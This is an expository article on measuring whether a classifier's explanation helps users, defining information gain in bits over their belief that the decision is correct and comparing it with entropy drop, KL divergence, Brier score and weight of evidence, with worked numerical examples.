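# Measuring Whether a Classifier's Explanation Helps Users by the Information It Adds to Their Belief in the Decision

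## The question the measure answers

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several categories. For example, it might label a photograph "husky" or "wolf", or a hotel review "genuine" or "fake". The category it assigns to an input is its decision. The most accurate classifiers are too complicated for a person to follow step by step, so researchers in explainable AI (XAI) add an explanation, a display that connects the input with the output. Information gain measures whether the explanation helped the person who saw it, by calculating in bits how far their belief in the decision moved toward the truth.

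Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "husky", and the user thinks there is a 70% chance that the label is right. A heat map then highlights the animal's muzzle and ears in red, and the user raises that estimate to 90%. If the animal is a husky, the heat map helped. If it is a wolf, the heat map left the user worse off, because it lowered the chance they gave to the truth from 30% to 10%. The user could see the same heat map and be equally satisfied with it in both cases.

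A heat map can also help by lowering the user's belief in the classifier's decision. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) describes a dog classifier that had learned to detect huskies by the snow around them. If the heat map marked the snow in red, the user would have a reason to lower their belief in the label "husky" from 70% to 40%, which would be an improvement if the animal were actually a wolf.

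### Kinds of explanation

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines an explanation as a function of the input's features and the classifier's prediction. Its output can take many forms, but most studies with users rely on a handful of them.

Explanations of text classifiers usually highlight words in the input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used method for choosing those words. LIME makes many copies of the input with some words removed, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with copies closer to the original counting for more. The words with the largest weights form the explanation. In the paper's example, a classifier predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME marks "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against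 it.

A heat map, or saliency map, does the same for an image by colouring each region according to its importance score. LIME can produce one by greying out patches of the image instead of deleting words. Other methods use the gradient, which measures how much the classifier's output would change if a given pixel changed slightly.

Some explanations consist of other inputs. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, showed people a photograph together with four pictures from the classifier's training data, two from each category in question. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different decision. For example, an applicant refused a loan might learn that a higher income would have secured it. Not every such change is useful to the applicant, since nobody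 can act on advice to become younger, as Nauta and colleagues point out in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022).

Written reasons have become common with large language models, which produce an answer and a justification in the same fluent prose. When such a model picks an answer to a question, it acts as the classifier, and the user again has to decide whether to believe it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that these models have no access to the internal processes that generate their outputs, so their written reasons are unlikely to come from introspection.

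### Belief, bits and entropy

Belief in the decision is the probability that a user assigns to the decision being correct. Many classifiers also output a confidence score with each decision. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023) describes this score as the chance that the model's prediction is correct, which can be taken as the predicted probability of the top category. The classifier's score and the user's belief therefore concern the same event, but they can differ. A user who has seen the classifier fail before may believe 60% when the displayed score is 97%. Belief in the decision is also narrower than trust in the classifier as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use, and a user can sensibly have one without the other.

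The unit for changes in belief is the bit, which comes from information theory. Someone who learns how a fair coin landed receives one bit. Two tosses give two bits, because there are four equally likely results. In general, an outcome that a person gave probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, which is one bit when p is 1/2, two when p is 1/4, and three when p is 1/8.

If a bent coin lands heads nine times in ten, seeing heads gives 0.15 bits of information and seeing tails gives 3.32. The average, weighted by how often each side comes up, is 0.47 bits. This is the coin's entropy, which measures how uncertain the toss is before it happens. Entropy is highest for a fair coin, at one bit, and zero for a coin with two heads.

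A user's belief in a decision works like a coin with "right" on one side and "wrong" on the other.

| Belief in the decision | Surprise if it is right (bits) | Surprise if it is wrong (bits) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.51 | 1.74 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |

When the user of the husky classifier goes from 70% to 90% sure that the photograph shows a husky, the entropy of the belief falls by 0.41 bits. It falls by that much whatever animal is in the photograph, because entropy depends only on how sure the user is, and people can become surer of something false. The surprise at the truth also depends on which animal is there. It falls from 0.51 to 0.15 bits if the animal is a husky and rises from 1.74 to 3.32 bits if it is a wolf. Information gain is the drop in this surprise, or equivalently the base-2 logarithm of the later probability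 of the truth divided by the earlier one. The same heat map therefore has an information gain of +0.36 bits in the first case and −1.58 bits in the second.

### Plausible, faithful, useful

Researchers praise explanations for several qualities but often confuse the terms for them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use plausibility to mean how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness to mean how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they add that an explanation can be plausible even if it is unfaithful or the model was wrong. Usefulness is a third quality, which Guo and colleagues define as the improvement an explanation brings to performance on a stated task. For information gain, that task is judging whether the decision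 is correct.

Plausibility is the easiest of these to measure. Researchers can ask people how reasonable an explanation looks, or compute how much a heat map overlaps with the regions that people marked as important. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed new explanation methods. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, more than any other criterion. Plausibility also depends on who is judging. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which a layperson may find convincing but a doctor may recognize as wrong.

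An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared heat maps from several popular methods with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a classifier or training data. They found a striking resemblance. The outlines are a plausible explanation because they fall on the bird or the dog, where a viewer expects a competent classifier to look. But they cannot be a faithful explanation, because they don't depend on the classifier. They also can't help the user decide whether to believe the label, beyond what a second look at the photograph would do, because they would be the same if the classifier had given a different label.

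Adebayo and colleagues suspected that some real methods were not much better. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random values, layer by layer, and recomputed the heat maps. Guided Backpropagation's maps did not change even as the network lost everything it had learned, while plain gradient maps and those from Grad-CAM, another common method, did. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this. Its experiments indicate that the test's outcome depends on the task the network was trained for, and that Guided Backpropagation passes on tasks built for the experiments. This weakens the case against that one method, but the paper accepts the principle behind the test, that a heat map which does not depend on the model is no good for explaining it.

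An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. The highlights always misrepresent the classifier's reasoning, but users would still do better with them, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct decisions. The system would therefore score very well on information gain.

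*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) provides an example of the opposite kind. The researchers trained two image networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested each on 303,768 decisions from that hospital, a second American site and Vietnam. For one of the networks, the heat map has an exact mathematical tie to the decision. Before negative values are cut off, the map's values add up to a fixed multiple of the network's score for the disease, apart from a constant. The researchers scored each map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest, a rough stand-in for anatomical plausibility, and measured how often a correct positive finding scored higher than a wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. The figure was 48% at the training hospital, 49% at the second American site and 62% in Vietnam. The network's own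 confidence distinguished correct findings from wrong ones better at all three. The likely reason is that when this network wrongly reports a disease with confidence, it is responding to strong evidence that is also in the chest. No radiologists took part, so the study did not measure anyone's belief, and another feature of the maps might have been more informative.

The Vietnamese figure bears on a disagreement about how much faithfulness matters. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system. The best defence of their view is that a link between good-looking explanations and correct decisions may not last if it has no basis in the classifier's reasoning. But in the X-ray study, the link changed from one hospital to another even for maps tied exactly to the score. Faithfulness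 may protect well against some failures, but it did not protect against this one. Whether an explanation moves users toward the truth should therefore be measured where they will use it.

### Whether the decision is correct, and what the decision was

A user can be unsure whether a classifier's decision is correct, or unsure what the classifier decided. Yang and colleagues used a photograph of a barn that their classifier labelled "flagpole". A person who sees only the photograph will correctly call it a barn, but will probably also guess that the classifier said "barn", which is wrong. Yang and colleagues call agreement with the true category "accuracy" and agreement with the classifier's output "fidelity", and they stress that a participant can score high on one and low on the other.

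As a measure of belief in the decision, information gain concerns whether the decision is correct. The user can see what the decision was but doesn't know whether it was right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) put people in this position in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed participants exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, together with an AI system's answers, and asked them to judge whether each answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong. The problems were meant to be too hard for the participants to solve, because people who can check an answer themselves don't need the explanation.

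Much of the literature instead tests whether explanations help predict the model's decision. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people look at line charts with highlighted regions and predict whether a simulated AI would assign each chart to Class A or Class B. The test trials had to hide the AI's decision, since participants would have had nothing to predict if they could see it. Buçinca and colleagues, in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), included a task in which participants saw the true fat content of a plate of food and chose the decision they thought the AI would make. Participants therefore knew the truth but not the decision, the reverse of a user's normal situation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests, without human participants, whether a language model's written reasons help other models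 predict its behaviour. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, remark that few studies measure whether explanations help people predict the truth rather than the model's output.

Researchers study simulatability, the ease with which a person can predict a classifier's output, because it is useful evidence that the person understands the classifier. But it is a poor measure of whether the person can judge if the output is correct. Someone who has worked out that the husky classifier responds to snow can predict its output for any photograph and still not know whether the animal is a husky. In Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, users could learn that highlighted punctuation means a wrong answer without being able to predict what the system will answer. People can also seem to understand a classifier just because they know the right answers. If it is right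 nine times in ten, those who simply name the true category will predict its output nine times in ten. Hase and Bansal guard against this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) by balancing the items between correct and incorrect decisions.

### Another quantity with the same name

"Information gain" is also the name of a quantity used to produce heat maps. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that takes a small patch of an image, estimates what the classifier's output would be without it, and computes how much the category probabilities differ with and without the patch. A patch whose removal changes the output a lot has a high information gain and appears bright on the map. A companion map shows which patches count for or against a single category. In the paper's leading example, the classifier mistook a parachute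 for a balloon, and the companion map marked the orange fabric as evidence for "balloon" and the rope as evidence against it.

The formulas look alike because both use the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities. But in Yi and colleagues' method, all the probabilities come from the classifier, and no user is involved. The calculation also doesn't use the true category, so the method works just as well when the classifier mistakes a parachute for a balloon. Their information gain is never negative, whereas the gain over a user's belief is negative whenever an explanation leads the user away from the truth. The abbreviation IG is also ambiguous, because it can stand for integrated gradients, another method of colouring pixels.

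## How information gain over a belief is defined and computed

Let p₀ be the baseline belief in a decision and p₁ the user's belief after the explanation. The information gain on that decision, in bits, is

log₂(p₁ / p₀) if the decision was correct, and

log₂((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)) if it was wrong.

A gain of one bit means the probability assigned to the truth doubled, and a gain of −1 bit means it halved. If the belief does not change, the gain is zero.

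Hope and Korb (2004), in *A Bayesian Metric for Evaluating Machine Learning Algorithms*, used the same pair of formulas to score classifiers. Here p₁ is the probability that a classifier gives to a category, and p₀ is the category's prior probability, estimated from its frequency in the test data. They computed a term for every category and averaged them. With only two possibilities, such as "right" and "wrong", the two terms are equal, so their average is the gain defined above. The same calculation measures an explanation when the user's belief replaces the classifier's.

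Hope and Korb included p₀ to fix a flaw in an older reward. In 1952 the statistician I. J. Good proposed 1 + log₂ p for a correct prediction made with probability p, which measures gain over a fixed baseline of 50%. Hope and Korb imagine a lazy expert diagnosing a disease that 10% of people carry, who reports with 90% confidence that each patient doesn't have it. Good's reward gives this expert an average of 0.531 bits per patient for no work, whereas the expert scores zero if the baseline is 90%.

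### The log score and honest reports

A single gain depends heavily on luck, so studies need the average over many decisions. The log score is log₂ of the probability given to the truth. Since the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, the average gain equals the average log score after the explanation minus the average log score under the baseline. A researcher can therefore compute it even when the baseline comes from other people, by averaging each group's log scores and subtracting.

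The order of scoring and averaging matters. Suppose two users without an explanation hold beliefs of 50% and 90% in a correct decision. Their average log score is −0.576, but the log score of their average belief, 70%, is −0.515. A researcher who used the group's average belief as the baseline would understate the explanation's information gain by 0.061 bits.

Roulston and Smith (2002), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts using information theory*, relate the log score to the returns on bets placed in proportion to the forecast probabilities. Suppose a bookmaker's odds are fair if the decision has a 70% chance of being correct, and a user whose belief has risen to 90% bets 90% of their money on "right" and the rest on "wrong". If the decision is correct, the user ends up with 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, times their original money. If it is wrong, they end up with 0.1/0.3, or a third of it.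 The information gain is the base-2 logarithm of that multiple, so a gain of one bit means the user's money doubles.

A study can only score the beliefs that users report, and a poor scoring rule would give users a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the study paid people in proportion to the probability they gave to the correct answer. Someone who is 80% sure would expect 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r) from reporting r, which is highest at r = 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if a forecaster's expected score is highest only when they report their true belief. The log score has this property. The table shows what a person who is 80% sure can expect from different reports.

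| Reported belief | Log score if right | Log score if wrong | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.51 | −1.74 | −0.759 |
| 80% | −0.32 | −2.32 | −0.722 |
| 90% | −0.15 | −3.32 | −0.786 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | −1.340 |

The same result holds for any belief q. The expected score is q log₂ r + (1 − q) log₂(1 − r). Its slope is proportional to q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r), which is zero only when r = q.

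Participants paid directly for their information gain could earn more by giving a bad first answer and then correcting it, because the gain subtracts the first report's log score from the second's. Experimenters can avoid this by paying for the log score of each report separately.

Hope and Korb object on related grounds to another scoring rule, proposed by Kononenko and Bratko, in which certainty in a right answer and certainty in a wrong one cancel out exactly. A rise in belief from 70% to 90% scores +0.363 bits if the decision is correct and -0.363 bits if it is wrong. If the classifier is right 80% of the time, the average is +0.218 bits, and a user could raise it to +0.309 by always claiming to be certain.

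### Information gain, belief shift and drop in entropy

Suppose an explanation always raises a user's belief from 70% to 90%, whatever the classifier decided, and the classifier is right 80% of the time. The user's belief was 10 percentage points too low before the explanation and is 10 points too high after it. In this case, three quantities that researchers might call the information in the explanation have very different values.

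| | Decision correct (80%) | Decision wrong (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain (bits) | +0.363 | −1.585 | −0.027 |
| Belief shift (bits) | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| Drop in entropy (bits) | 0.412 | 0.412 | 0.412 |

The average gain is 0.8 × 0.363 − 0.2 × 1.585, which is negative because the log score treats errors of equal size differently. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that when the true probability is above 50%, and one forecast is above it and another equally far below, the lower forecast has the better expected log score. That result applies here because the true probability is 80%. In the betting version, a user who made ten decisions and was right on eight would have 83% of their money left.

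Belief shift, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence), is

D(p₁ ‖ p₀) = p₁ log₂(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) log₂((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

This is an average of the same two gains, +0.363 and −1.585, but with weights of 90% and 10% instead of 80% and 20%, so it is the average gain the user would have if their new belief were right. The average gain in the example would be zero if the classifier were right 81.4% of the time. *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief* (2019) includes this dependence on the weights in its definition of information. It averages the gain from one belief to another over a third belief, called the view, and changing the view can change the sign of the result. When the view is the new belief itself, the result can't be negative, so a user who judges an explanation by their own new belief will always find it informative if it changed their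 belief.

Besides belief shift, the KL divergence can measure how far a user's answer is from the best possible answer. *Evaluating Bayesian Model Visualisations* (Stein and Williamson, 2022) uses it this way to test how well charts convey a statistical model. In the example, the best answer is 80%. The user's distance from it is D(0.8 ‖ 0.7) = 0.037 bits before the explanation and D(0.8 ‖ 0.9) = 0.064 bits after. The increase of 0.027 bits is the average loss in the table.

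The main alternative definition of "information gain" is the drop in entropy. Oaksford and Chater (1995), in *Information gain explains relevance which explains the selection task*, define it as a person's uncertainty before seeing some data minus their uncertainty after. They were studying a puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". People can't see the back of a card before turning it, so they can only estimate how much uncertainty each card would remove on average. The definition makes sense for that task, but an explanation can make a user surer of a wrong decision, and this would also count as a gain.

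### An explanation that helps

Now suppose the user starts with an 80% belief that the decision is correct, which matches the classifier's accuracy. The explanation looks sensible for 90% of correct decisions and 30% of wrong ones, and the user knows these rates. Out of 100 decisions, 72 are correct with a sensible-looking explanation and 6 are wrong with one, so when the explanation looks sensible, the user's belief should rise to 72/78, or 92.3%. An odd-looking explanation accompanies 8 correct decisions and 14 wrong ones, so it should lower the user's belief to 8/22, or 36.4%.

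| Explanation | Decision | Share of cases | Belief after | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks sensible | Correct | 72% | 92.3% | +0.206 |
| Looks sensible | Wrong | 6% | 92.3% | −1.379 |
| Looks odd | Correct | 8% | 36.4% | −1.138 |
| Looks odd | Wrong | 14% | 36.4% | +1.670 |

The gains, weighted by their shares, average 0.209 bits per decision. If the explanation had let the user know for certain whether each decision was correct, the average gain would have been 0.722 bits, the entropy of an 80% belief. The user therefore receives 0.209/0.722, or 29%, of the available information. OpenML's *kb relative information score* divides Kononenko and Bratko's score by the entropy of the categories in the same way, which helps when comparing easy and hard tasks.

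The largest contribution to the average gain comes from the 14% of cases where an odd-looking explanation warned the user about a wrong decision. Even a good explanation sometimes leaves the user worse off, here in another 14% of cases. The gains vary so much that one user would need about 55 decisions before the expected average was two standard errors above zero.

In this example, the average belief shift and the average drop in entropy are also 0.209 bits. The three averages always agree for a user who starts with the right base rate and revises their belief correctly, and they equal the mutual information between what the explanation looks like and whether the decision is correct. The three measures can still differ on a single decision. An odd-looking explanation raises the user's entropy by 0.224 bits because it moves their belief from 80% to 36.4%, which is closer to 50%. A researcher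 who recorded only the drop in entropy would count these useful warnings as losses.

Guo and colleagues define the value of information as how much seeing a signal improves the expected performance of an ideally rational agent. If performance is measured by the log score, the signal in this example is worth 0.209 bits. That value comes entirely from the gap between 90% and 30%. If explanations looked sensible equally often for correct and wrong decisions, their appearance could not help anyone judge a decision. The rates were nearly equal for the chest heat maps that Chapagai and colleagues tested at two American hospitals.

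### What the baseline should include

A user can gain information during an experiment without any help from the explanation. Suppose a user starts with 70% belief in every decision and, without seeing an explanation, learns that the classifier is right 80% of the time. If they raise their belief in every decision to 80%, their average gain is 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.3), or 0.037 bits, even though they can't tell correct decisions from wrong ones any better than before.

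Suppose this user had learned the classifier's accuracy and seen the helpful explanations in the same session. Their gain would be 0.246 bits if measured from their original 70%, but 15% of that would come from the accuracy figure. Comparing them with users who knew only the accuracy would give the correct gain of 0.209 bits. The same correction increases the measured loss from the misleading explanation, which raises belief to 90%. The loss is 0.027 bits for a user who starts at 70%, but 0.064 bits for one who already knew that the classifier was right 80% of the time.

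The choice of baseline therefore determines what the information gain measures. A comparison with the user's own earlier belief measures how much they gained from everything that happened in between, including a second look at the input. A comparison with users who know only the classifier's accuracy measures what the explanation adds to that one easily obtained number. A placebo explanation also controls for the effect of seeing something that resembles an explanation.

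### Calibration and discrimination

The explanation that always lifts belief to 90% changes the user's overall confidence, while the one that sometimes looks odd helps them tell decisions apart. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that any strictly proper score can be split into a term for each of these effects and a third for the difficulty of the task. Working in weather forecasting, he calls the terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The calculation for the log score follows.

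Sort the decisions into groups according to the belief that the user stated. Let p be the stated belief in a group, f the share of decisions in that group that were correct, and a the share that were correct overall. Then

- uncertainty is the entropy of a,
- discrimination is the average of D(f ‖ a), and
- miscalibration is the average of D(f ‖ p).

The user's average surprise at the truth equals uncertainty minus discrimination plus miscalibration. An explanation doesn't change which decisions are correct, so uncertainty is the same before and after it and cancels out:

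average information gain = rise in discrimination + fall in miscalibration.

For the explanation that always lifts belief to 90%, discrimination is zero throughout because the user has the same belief about every decision. Miscalibration rises from 0.037 to 0.064 bits, which accounts for the entire loss. The user of the helpful explanation is perfectly calibrated both times, and their 0.209 bits come entirely from discrimination.

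Most real users will probably show a mixture. Suppose someone sees the helpful explanations but treats a sensible-looking one as near proof, becoming 99% confident instead of 92.3%. They sort the decisions just as well as before, so their discrimination is still 0.209 bits, but overconfidence removes 0.104 bits, about half of the benefit. At 99.9% confidence, they have a net average loss of 0.085 bits. Bröcker similarly concludes that when forecasts are badly calibrated, the better-informed one doesn't necessarily score better, because poor calibration can outweigh the extra information.

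Separating calibration from discrimination helps explanation designers because the two problems need different remedies. A user with poor calibration may need only an accuracy figure or practice with feedback. If discrimination is low, the explanation may lack the relevant information or the user may have missed it, and correcting the user's overall confidence won't fix either problem.

A user can score above zero on the discrimination term even when their beliefs point the wrong way. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, explains that a forecasting system can have resolution even if its forecasts are wrong, as long as it separates one type of outcome from another. A user who read the helpful explanations backwards, believing 36.4% when they looked sensible and 92.3% when they looked odd, would still score 0.209 bits on this term. They would also have 1.104 bits of miscalibration,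 for an average loss of 0.90 bits. Researchers should also check that users gave higher beliefs to correct decisions than to wrong ones.

Small samples can make discrimination look better than it is. If a user gives thirty decisions thirty different beliefs, each group contains one decision, f is always 0 or 1, and discrimination looks perfect. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* describes the general form of this bias, in which the split gives too optimistic an estimate of the score a forecaster could reach through recalibration. Larger groups reduce the bias, but they may combine different beliefs, such as 85% and 95%. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves the split for every proper scoring rule on the condition that all forecasts in a group have the same value, so the terms of such a mixed group may no longer add up exactly. The average gain has neither problem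 because it needs no grouping.

### Beliefs of 0 and 100%, and the Brier score

A user who reports 100% for a decision that turns out to be wrong gave the truth a probability of zero, so their gain is minus infinity. One such answer makes the study's average minus infinity too. Hope and Korb defend this penalty by arguing that any measure consistent with information theory must penalize misplaced certainty without limit. The penalty also fits the case of a bettor who stakes everything on the wrong outcome. But a participant who drags a slider to 100% may mean only that they are very sure.

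Extreme baselines can also make the gain infinite or undefined. If a user's belief in a wrong decision falls from 100% to 90%, the gain is infinite. The gain is undefined if the belief stays at 100%, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

The usual remedy is to keep beliefs within a fixed range, such as 1% to 99%. The choice of limits can decide the result. A user who goes from 70% belief in a wrong decision to certainty loses 4.9 bits with an upper limit of 99% and 8.2 bits with one of 99.9%. If this happened in 5% of cases, the average would be 0.166 bits lower with the 99.9% limit than with the 99% limit, a difference equal to most of what the helpful explanation gained. Researchers should therefore fix the limits before they see the data and show how the result changes with other limits.

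Another option is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated belief and the outcome, which is 1 if the decision was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better, and the worst possible score is 1. The Brier score is also strictly proper, so honest reports still do best, and it splits into calibration and discrimination in the same way. But it has no unit, so a change of 0.05 can't be read as a number of bits or as a multiple of the bettor's money.

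The two scores can give different results on whether an explanation helped. When an explanation always raises belief from 70% to 90%, the average Brier score is 0.17 both before and after, because errors of equal size count equally. The user whose belief rose to 99.9% after every sensible-looking explanation lost 0.085 bits, but their Brier score improved from 0.160 to 0.111.

Which result to trust depends on what the user will do with the belief. Gneiting and Raftery describe Schervish's way of comparing the scores, which starts from a choice between two actions. The threshold q is how sure a person must be before acting, and it depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Either score can be written as a sum over all thresholds. The Brier score weights them equally, while the log score weights each by 1/(q(1 − q)), which is about 25 times as large at 99% as at 50%. The log score is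 therefore the better guide when someone might take a drastic step because they are nearly certain. For everyday choices at moderate odds, the Brier score is a reasonable alternative. Reporting both would show whether a few extreme answers produced the result.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) used the Brier score in an experiment on house prices. Participants saw six features of a house and some information from a classifier, then divided 100 points among a low, a medium and a high price according to how likely each seemed. The score was based on the likelihood each participant gave to the answer they chose, so it measured belief in their own answer rather than in the classifier's decision, which two of the three groups never saw.

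### Weight of evidence

Le and colleagues showed their participants weights of evidence, which are also logarithms of a ratio. Weight of evidence measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis by comparing how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) uses it to build explanations that list how much each feature counts for or against a category. In the paper's medical example, a fever is twice as likely in patients with flu as in those without it. A fever therefore doubles the odds of flu, and its weight is log₂ 2, or one bit.

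The same calculation works when the hypothesis is "this decision is correct". In the helpful case, a sensible-looking explanation is three times as likely for a correct decision as for a wrong one, so its weight is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. An odd-looking one is seven times as likely for a wrong decision as for a correct one, so its weight is −log₂ 7 = −2.807 bits. On this scale, Bayes' theorem becomes addition. A belief of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, or 2 bits. A sensible-looking explanation raises this to 2 + 1.585 = 3.585 bits, which is odds of 12 to 1, or a belief of 92.3%.

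Alvarez-Melis and colleagues value this measure because it separates the evidence from the base rate, which people often neglect. They interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners who had tried their tool. Most could use it to answer questions, although some struggled with the idea of prior probabilities.

Information gain depends on the user's starting belief. The same 1.585 bits of evidence move one user from 50% to 75% and another from 99% to 99.7%. If the decision is correct, the first gains 0.585 bits and the second only 0.010, because the second was already almost certain. Weight of evidence, the change in a user's log-odds, also doesn't depend on whether the decision is correct. It equals the gain the user would have if the decision were correct minus the gain they would have if it were wrong. For the move from 70% to 90%, that is 0.363 + 1.585 = 1.948 bits, even though the explanation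 behind it was worthless. A large change in log-odds shows that an explanation was persuasive, but outcomes are needed to tell whether users were right to be persuaded.

### Measures of understanding and of surprise at the prediction

Cope and McBurney (2021), in *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness*, also compare a person before and after an explanation, but they compare the person's understanding. Their measure is the person's understanding of a phenomenon at the end minus their understanding at the start. It lies between −1 and 1, and is negative if the explanation confused them. Understanding is the product of several factors: whether the person says they understand, how much they know about the phenomenon, how compactly they store that knowledge, how far it connects with the rest of what they know, and how well they can use it. Someone who says they don't understand therefore scores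 zero for understanding, even if they could pass every test.

The definition relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, and on AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes perfect inferences. Cope and McBurney acknowledge that neither is computable and call for substitutes. Experiments therefore cannot report this measure as defined, whereas information gain can be computed from just two stated beliefs and the outcome.

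Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, treat explaining as a way to reduce the user's surprise at a prediction. They measure this reduction by I(e; ŷ | u), the mutual information between the explanation e and the prediction ŷ, given u, a summary of what the user already makes of the input. The summary might be the guess of a simpler model that the user has in mind. Conditioning on u makes the measure personal, since an explanation that only repeats what the user knows scores zero.

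They work out the case where all the quantities follow a normal distribution and the explanation consists of a few features of the input. The measure is then half the logarithm of the ratio between the prediction's variance given u alone and its variance given both u and the chosen features. Features that halve the remaining standard deviation provide one bit. The best explanation is the set of features that, together with u, predicts the classifier's output most accurately, and their algorithm finds it by regression. They tested it on an aerial photograph of Helsinki, where the task was to predict a pixel's brightness from nearby pixels. They used the average brightness of the neighbouring pixels to represent the user's knowledge, so the experiment did not record any real person's beliefs.

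Jung and Nardelli's measure concerns what the classifier predicts, as does the information transfer rate in experiments where people guess the classifier's output. Under their measure, an explanation scores the same whether the prediction is right or wrong. The measure is also not useful when the user can already see the decision, because no uncertainty about the prediction remains. If we replace ŷ with the correctness of the decision and count the displayed decision as part of what the user knows, we get the average information gain of a perfectly calibrated user. That gain is zero for an ideal user, who already extracts everything there is to know from the input and the decision.

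## What an explanation could add for an ideal user

In theory, an explanation may add no information for an ideal user. Software usually computes the explanation from the input and the classifier's prediction, and an ideal user would already have extracted all the information in both.

Guo and colleagues prove a precise version of this claim. Their setting is a decision problem, which consists of an unknown state of the world, a set of actions, and a score for each combination of action and state. For belief in the decision, the state is whether the classifier was right, and the actions might be accepting or rejecting its label. Let X be the input's features, Ŷ the prediction and Z the explanation, and let R(·) be the best average score that anyone could reach with the information in the brackets. Proposition 1 is then

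R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

The proposition assumes that the explanation depends only on the features and the prediction, and that the user sees all the features involved. It also assumes an ideal user, who knows how often each combination of features, prediction and explanation occurs with each state, revises their beliefs by Bayes' theorem, and always takes the action with the best expected score.

Because x and ŷ determine z, someone who sees all three is looking at the same set of cases as someone who sees only x and ŷ. The probability of each state is therefore the same for both, and so are the best action and its average score. Guo and colleagues derive this result from a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which also covers explanations with a random element, such as LIME's. A signal made by processing another signal, possibly with added noise but with no further information about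 the state, is called a garbling. Under the theorem, a garbling is never worth more than the original signal.

A corollary is that the classifier's prediction doesn't help an ideal user either if the user sees every feature that the classifier uses, because then R(X, Ŷ) = R(X). The objection to explanations therefore applies to predictions too, and anyone who thinks a classifier can help people in this setting has already accepted that they are not ideal users.

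### What real users leave unused

An ideal user doesn't need a heat map to discover that the husky classifier responds to snow, because they already know how often the label "husky" is wrong on snowy photographs. Real users rarely know such things, and they also overlook much of what they see. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, give an example in which the state depends on whether two coin tosses match, so one toss alone is uninformative but both together determine the state.

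The same can happen with an explanation. Suppose a form has two boxes, applicants tick each one half the time, independently of the other, and a classifier is wrong exactly when only one box is ticked. A user who considers the boxes one at a time stays at 50% belief in every decision. If the explanation is a red mark that appears whenever only one box is ticked, a user who knows what it means becomes certain whether each decision is right, and gains one bit per decision. An ideal user gains nothing, because they had already compared the boxes.

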